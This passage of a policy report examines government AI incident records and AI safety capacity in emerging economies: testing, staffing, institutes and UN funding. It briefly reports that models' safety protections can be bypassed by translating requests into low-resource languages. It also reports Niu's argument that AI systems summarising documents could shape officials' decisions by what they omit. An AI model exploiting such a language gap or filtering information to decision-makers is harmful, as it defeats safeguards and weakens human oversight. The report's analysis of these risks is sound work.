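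The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor had the final say but depended on officials who chose which reports reached him and drafted his decisions. Niu describes a chancellor who tested the court by presenting a deer and calling it a horse, then punished the officials who contradicted him. After that, few would tell the emperor anything unwelcome. In Niu's view, AI systems that select, summarise and draft documents could gain similar influence without anyone plotting it. A minister still signs the decision but lacks the time to check the polished draft against the full record. The same systems may help an administration deal with complaints and errors internally, so that fewer become public.

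The study tests one implication of this argument, that governments with more digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main variables are:

- **Recorded incidents.** The AI Incident Database collects failures and controversies from press reports and other public sources. Niu records whether it contains at least one incident for a country in a given year, and separately how many there were per million people.
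- **Online services.** A United Nations index scores the range and sophistication of each government's digital services from 0 to 1.
- **Education and skills.** This is another part of the same UN survey.
- **AI talent.** LinkedIn data give the share of a country's workforce with AI skills.

Niu also controls for income per person, urbanisation and high-technology exports. In simplified form, the main model is:

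incident recorded (1 or 0) = country effect + year trend + b × online services the year before + controls

The country effect removes fixed differences between countries, such as size or language, so the model compares each country with itself in other years. The trend accounts for steady growth in AI. Niu also fits a logit model, which models the odds of an incident and can use only countries that had incidents in some years but not others.

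| Outcome | Explanatory variable | Estimate (standard error) | Countries | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 10 | 80 |
| Any incident, main model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 10 | 80 |
| Any incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 6 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 10 | 80 |

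In the main model, a rise of 0.1 in the online services score is associated with a chance of any recorded incident the following year that is about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1. In the logit model, the same rise in the score is associated with roughly half the odds of an incident. Niu reports that estimate as statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is based on six countries and would not be significant at that level under a stricter test suited to so few countries.

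Online services had no clear link with the number of incidents per person. Niu concludes that digital administration affects whether any failures become public, rather than how many do. This conclusion is shaky because the last model, which Niu describes as covering only years with a recorded incident, seems to include years with none. It has 80 observations, as many as the model for all years.

Niu calls the analysis a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it can't rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that capable governments have fewer failures. The number of recorded incidents is the number of failures multiplied by the share that become public. A government with 100 failures, of which 5% become public, would have five recorded incidents, the same as a government with 20 failures, of which 25% become public.

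Niu cites two scandals in highly digitised states to show that silence can hide harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically claimed debts from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards led to systematic errors in childcare benefits. Harm built up in both countries for a long time before the authorities corrected it. These cases prove that silence can hide harm, but two known scandals are not enough to estimate how often it does.

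Other explanations are possible. The database includes failures by private companies, which better government websites would probably not keep out of the newspapers. Press interest in AI jumped after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a steady yearly trend does not capture that. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the annual data contain less information than 80 independent observations would. Niu's reading is plausible and worth testing, but the statistics support it only weakly.

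Auditors could test Niu's claim more directly by drawing 500 automated decisions at random from each of several agencies, checking them for errors, and comparing the error rates with the incidents each agency had made public. If the more digitised agencies made fewer errors, their clean records would be accurate. If they made as many errors but reported fewer, Niu would be right. To draw the sample, auditors need to know which systems an agency runs, and the Global Center on AI Governance found that only 18% of countries require governments to disclose this. Niu also proposes that AI systems log the documents they left out of a briefing as well as those they used, so that a reviewer could spot a pattern in the omissions.

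The ten countries in the study are all rich, so its results may not apply elsewhere. In a country with few technology reporters, an AI failure may go unrecorded however well or badly the government is run. The Global Center on AI Governance documented unacceptably risky uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, and Kenya and Ghana are among its five highest-scoring African countries. The governments of Kenya and Ghana may have misused AI more than their neighbours did, or local journalists and campaigners may have been better at discovering misuse. In either case, an index that deducted points for each known incident would penalise both countries and favour governments whose failures went unreported.

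## Field reports from emerging economies

Two recent reports draw on people who work on AI policy and testing in emerging economies and can see gaps that country indexes don't show.

### Where the accounts come from

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), co-published by the Brookings Institution, draws on desk research and six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025. More than 30 panelists spoke, including former ministers, directors of agencies in charge of AI policy, company staff and academics, and over 1,000 people took part. All ten members of ASEAN, the main organisation of Southeast Asian states, were represented, as was Timor-Leste, which was about to join. Chua, Tham and Okolo warn that their country profiles cover what speakers thought important and are not comprehensive.

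The thirty-odd panelists average about three per country, or fewer because some contributors work in Europe or North America. Chua and colleagues thank only one contributor with a listed post in Laos, at the UN Development Programme. AI Safety Asia also trains officials, so it has an interest in finding that they need training.

For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias interviewed 20 people from civil society, assurance firms and universities who test or audit AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, published the report in February 2026. The interviewees know what testing costs and what holds it up, but they also earn their living from it, and Dias mentions no serving officials among them. Twenty interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

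UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a more systematic method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, in which a government answers questions about law, society, the economy, education and infrastructure. According to Chua and colleagues, Indonesia and the Philippines had used it to develop policy tools by mid-2025, five other Southeast Asian countries were partway through, and Timor-Leste was preparing to start. In Latin America, Chile published an early assessment in 2023, and its government sent Congress an AI bill the following year. The assessments grew out of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, so they are better at showing whether a country has a data protection law than whether it has people who can test AI systems. Governments also help to carry out their own assessments, which may make the results lenient.

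### Staff and a clear mandate

Low wages and a lack of training routes limit the supply of AI specialists in the Philippines. Britain also has trouble filling government AI posts, but a British engineer who turns down the civil service may well stay in London, whereas Dias's interviewees described skilled people leaving poorer countries. Specialists in those countries also have less work to stay for. One interviewee said that the companies paying for AI assurance in the Global South are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do it because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Without local rules, few local companies buy assurance, and a government that later wants testers will find few to hire.

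Training can help a little. Dias describes a two-day AI Safety Asia course for directorate-level officials in Indonesia and a four-day course for the senior managers who carry out policy. The longer one covered frontier risks. As with most of the courses described earlier, no published results show what participants learned.

Cambodia has not settled what the officials responsible for AI may do. The telecommunications ministry leads on AI, while the science ministry helped start work on a national strategy. A draft of that strategy, released in June 2025, contained 41 measures. But the country had no AI-specific rules, even voluntary ones, and the two laws it regards as the foundation for any such rules, on cybersecurity and personal data, had been in draft since 2022 and 2023. In Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, by contrast, several agencies have overlapping mandates. Thai policy is also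 vulnerable to changes of government.

Some governments may hesitate to give an agency strong powers even if they could staff it. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act provoked threats of tariffs, and that a country dependent on foreign aid would be less able than the EU to withstand such pressure. No interviewee is quoted as having seen a poorer country threatened this way, but the fear is reasonable and may stop governments from proposing a law.

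### Money, computing power and access to models

Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 and is still building basic infrastructure, so it has little to spend on AI safety. Many of Dias's interviewees also saw a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. The United States has about 75% of the world's clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. Renting GPUs from Google costs about $500 to $64,000 a month, depending on their performance.

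That looks prohibitive for a university group, but for a government it depends on the test. Dias gives the example of HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford University that covered 30 models. It cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Dias puts the minimum hardware for a medium or large model at up to eight GPUs, on which those hours would take more than three months. But a government interested in one model would need only a fraction of that. AISI's Zero Energy test also cost little to run, although specialists needed months to build it.

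A poorer government could probably afford to run many tests that it could not afford to design. Free software such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot narrows this gap somewhat, but the government would still need staff who can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken test.

Governments also can't get access to unreleased models just by spending money. India has the second-largest share of ChatGPT visitors, after the United States, but this has not given its government the early access that AISI has. When the US government restricted access to advanced American models in the summer of 2026, some Indians called for faster development of Indian ones. An Indian model would make the country less dependent on American ones, but it would not help officials find out what the American models can do.

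Governments can also lack access to evidence after an incident. American privacy law bars companies from giving foreign authorities the contents of personal communications, even anonymised, unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States. An investigator in a country without one might therefore be unable to get the messages that show how someone misused a chatbot.

### Tests that fit the country

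The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used test of bias, covers age, disability, gender, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, one of the most common grounds for discrimination in India. Before Indian researchers could run an experiment with an adapted version, they had to go through the question templates by hand, removing some and adding others. They also had to hire people to check that the questions made sense in India, machine-translate them into seven languages, have human translators check the results and devise new measures.

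Other Indian groups have done similar work. The nonprofit Tattle brought together social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, who produced about 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. In August 2026, a research group at the engineering university IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for testing AI in Indian languages, accents and dialects, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The platform also covers safety and Indian legal reasoning. India has many software engineers, but smaller countries may have nobody to do this work, and some have very little text from which to build a test. Chua and colleagues found that a shortage of good Khmer data was a significant obstacle in Cambodia.

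Testing AI models in different languages matters for frontier risk as well as fairness. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A criminal in any country can translate a request into such a language. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in Khmer, that is as much a problem for the UK as for Cambodia, and Cambodians are better placed to discover it.

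Local law can also make safety assessment harder. AICE Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, wanted to assess AI safety using data from several African countries. Because of data protection rules and limits on moving data across borders, it used blockchain encryption and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on local devices. Both are difficult and expensive. Dias thinks that anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for much less. If that is right, Kenya and its neighbours could make safety testing cheaper by amending a few rules. A privacy regulator might reply that people can sometimes be identified from anonymised data, so any exemption for such data would need conditions.

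### Incident records and a seat at the table

Indonesia's Satu Data ("One Data") initiative was supposed to improve the government's data collection, but it lost momentum because agencies implemented it unevenly. Chua and colleagues list the lack of good, standardised statistics among the region's shared problems. A government that cannot compile ordinary statistics consistently will struggle to keep a register of AI failures. Without one, it cannot tell whether fraud with cloned voices, for example, is rising or just getting more press coverage.

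The last gap is influence abroad. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none. Brunei attended none of the global AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Chua and colleagues suggest that countries may stay away because they have few officials or more urgent work. Several officials at the roundtables said their countries ought to be present. Brunei is a useful case because it is rich for its region but, with fewer than half a million people, short of officials.

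However, attendance is only a rough measure of influence. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of testing bodies, but it ran no models in the joint tests.

### India's institute

In December 2024 the Indian government told the upper house of parliament that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society on what an AI safety institute should do (Rajya Sabha, 2024). It also listed research projects, including work on auditing tools, reducing bias and making a trained model forget specific information. It announced the institute the following month. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, houses a central hub, and universities and companies take on projects. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was building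 trust among its partners and that tools and frameworks were in development.

In October 2026, 20 months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Dias and All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* both count India among the countries that already have one. The disagreement seems to be about what qualifies as an institute. India has a programme that funds safety research at universities, but it has not shown the public a team like AISI's that tests frontier models and reports to ministers. It is unclear how many people work at the hub.

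Dias puts India's initial allocation for trust and safety at about $2 million and Brazil's at about $7 million, compared with $65 million for the British institute in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same list puts the American institute at $82 million, several times other estimates of its budget. But even with a large error, India's allocation would be far smaller than Britain's.

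India has allocated 10,300 crore rupees, or a little over $1 billion, to the IndiaAI Mission over five years (a crore is ten million). The $2 million for trust and safety is roughly 0.2% of that. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted 2,000 crore for the mission in 2025–26, cut this to 800 during the year, and set aside 1,000 for 2026–27. Including the 19 crore spent in 2024–25, three years of funding would come to about 18% of the five-year allocation. Computing takes the largest share of the mission's spending, more than 40% according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*, which also describes funding for governance frameworks as limited.

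For *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) talked to people in Indian government, industry and civil society and found them divided over whether the country needed a safety institute at all. Some thought access to computing power mattered just as much. Chaudhuri calls the essay a set of "loose thoughts", and it draws on conversations with people who favoured putting safety first, so scepticism about an institute may have been more widespread in Delhi than the essay suggests.

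The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines* explains that the guidelines give the institute a role in research, standards and international cooperation, alongside two other new bodies, a policy coordination group and an expert committee that advises it. On paper, this gives test results a route to decision-makers, which the American center lacked in June 2026, but the route will matter only once there are results to send.

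### Brazil's bill

Brazil has put more of its effort into law. Its AI bill, which had not been enacted when Dias wrote, would require risk and impact assessments for different categories of AI system and let the AI regulator and sector regulators accredit professional assurers. All Tech Is Human lists Brazil among the countries where a second wave of safety institutes is emerging, but there is little sign so far of a Brazilian body publishing tests of frontier models.

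India has research projects but no legal duty for developers to take part, whereas Brazil would create a duty first and hope that assurers emerge to meet it. Brazil's approach may do more to increase the supply of testers, since Dias heard that foreign regulation creates demand, but it could also produce a lot of paperwork by people with little experience. A certificate from an assurer who can't find a model's weaknesses is arguably worse than none, since customers will rely on it.

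### Borrowing other countries' results

A small state can also base its rules on ones that others have tested. Brunei has gone furthest in this direction. A working group of 25 experts drafted its voluntary guide to AI ethics within three months, borrowing heavily from ASEAN's guide, and officials have looked at British principles for securing AI systems. This approach spared a small administration much trial and error, and panelists from the roundtable defended it as adaptation to local conditions rather than a loss of sovereignty.

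Test results are even easier to borrow than rules. If a model can take over a certain kind of network in London, it can take over the same kind in Nairobi, so there is little benefit in 100 governments repeating the test. Results on safeguards are harder to borrow. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models when the prompts are in English but only 50% when they are in Khmer. By the earlier worked example, the 50% result is useless to a cautious government, so a Cambodian official who trusted the English result could be worse off than one who had never read it.

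Governments that rely on British or American reports also risk having less to work with, since either country could decide to publish less. They still need someone who can understand the reports. If British ministers could leave out an important caveat, an official in a ministry with no technical staff is unlikely to do better.

A caption in the Hindustan Times article raised a more political objection, warning that if India waits, it "will inherit their answers". The worry is that whoever designs the tests decides which harms count. India's experience with caste supports this worry, though it is a reason to write some tests in India rather than all of them.

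### Regional and pooled testing

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, wanted the organisation to set up an AI safety network. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes regional capacity hubs, shared computing and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Pooling resources is economically attractive because five countries that can each afford two testers could together have a team of ten. Companies might also take one request from a region more seriously than five from small markets.

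ASEAN decides by consensus, but its members have different priorities. Malaysia hopes that AI will make it a high-income country, the Philippines worries about jobs in its call centres and back offices, and Vietnam concentrates on data protection and cybersecurity. Talks on an ASEAN digital trade agreement have reportedly slowed because members differ in how well they understand the subject and how ready they are. Chua and colleagues therefore recommend aligning national approaches instead of imposing uniform rules. Members would arguably agree more easily on a joint testing team than on joint rules, because a country could ignore the team's findings.

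The team would probably depend on Singapore, which already leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance. AI Safety Asia's observatory had counted 45 AI policy documents from Singapore since 2020 and 23 from the Philippines, the next highest. That dependence would repeat the "control gap" that Adan and colleagues saw in Kenya's part in the joint tests. The smaller members would need some say over what the team tests. Otherwise, they would only be using the services of an institute that is regional in name but run by Singapore.

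Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also favours pooling computing power between countries. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Shared computers would help researchers build models in local languages, but would help less with risk assessment, where the scarce resource is usually people.

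### The UN after the Geneva dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. For many of the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives, it was a rare chance to discuss AI governance as equals. A panel of 40 scientists, whom the UN selected from more than 2,600 candidates, had warned in a preliminary report the week before that poorer nations risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

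One of the four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' summary was that countries differ persistently in their computing power, data, skills and institutions, and that sustained investment is essential (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027.

Funding is the obvious test of the agreement's worth. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global fund, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions, to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. Shared equally among those 118 countries, that would be about $25 million each, as a single payment to cover skills, data and computing. Britain spends more than twice as much every year on AISI alone. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing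 options for AI capacity building* describes ways to raise or use the money, including bonds backed by donors' pledges, debt forgiveness for countries that commit to building AI capacity, and grants that depend on results.

Grants tied to results could reward the same things the indexes do, because trained officials and published strategies are easier to count than better risk assessments. Dias wants the fund to make AI assurance a core part of its work, and assurance is at least a skill that someone could examine.

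Some capacity-building is already under way. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that fourteen countries, including Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Brazil, have nominated institutions for a UN network of training and exchange centres. According to UNDP (2026), the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026 and were trying to move it "from launch to delivery" in October. That initiative is mainly about productivity rather than risk assessment.

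Chatham House is sympathetic to the UN process but says the dialogue can't bind the United States or China, could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce, and may matter less to the next secretary-general. Costa Rica made a more promising proposal, that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages. Countries could do all of this without a superpower's consent. A small state with no testers could still contribute an incident report that others could read, and would get other countries' reports in return.

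### Present harms or frontier risks

The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Many governments seem to agree. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they are not a representative sample. The two priorities may also be compatible, since a government might want capacity in order to make AI safer.

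The case for putting present harms first is strong. AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation have already fuelled violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Sudan, and criminals in Southeast Asia use AI for fraud on a large scale. A government that can't stop these harms isn't equipped to study hypothetical ones. Officials' time is also limited. If Timor-Leste's few computer specialists spent their time evaluating frontier models, pensions or vaccination records would probably suffer, and AISI would evaluate the same models better.

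Others worry that frontier risks are slipping off the agenda. India's AI summit in February 2026 had seven themes, and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect feared a "dilution of what was started at Bletchley", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. One of the organisers rejected the criticism and called the agenda comprehensive. *Indias AI Gambit* (2026), from the Indian think tank NatStrat, argues that a national strategy centred on social inclusion should also cover security.

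The main reply to the development-first view is that frontier risks cross borders. A criminal who runs a downloaded model in one country can attack a hospital in another. The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded once against AISI's weakly defended network. That result is more alarming for a provincial health office in a country where Chua and colleagues report poor cybersecurity than for a London bank. The states least able to study these models may also be among the easiest to attack.

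The two sides want much the same things for cyberattacks. Up-to-date software, backups, a list of the systems the government runs and someone on call at night are basic digital administration, and they are also the best available defence against attacks that use a more capable model. The two sides disagree more about biological weapons and loss of control. A low-income country can improve its disease surveillance, which it needs anyway, but its own tests of AI models would hardly change what a Californian or Chinese company does. It would gain more by pressing for a say in the international bodies where others might restrain those companies.

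Such a country might reasonably employ a handful of people to read foreign test results, keep the incident register, organise tests in local languages and maintain contact with their counterparts abroad. Most of their work would also help against ordinary fraud. Even that is probably too much to expect in Myanmar during the civil war, and outsiders would have to do the testing in Burmese.
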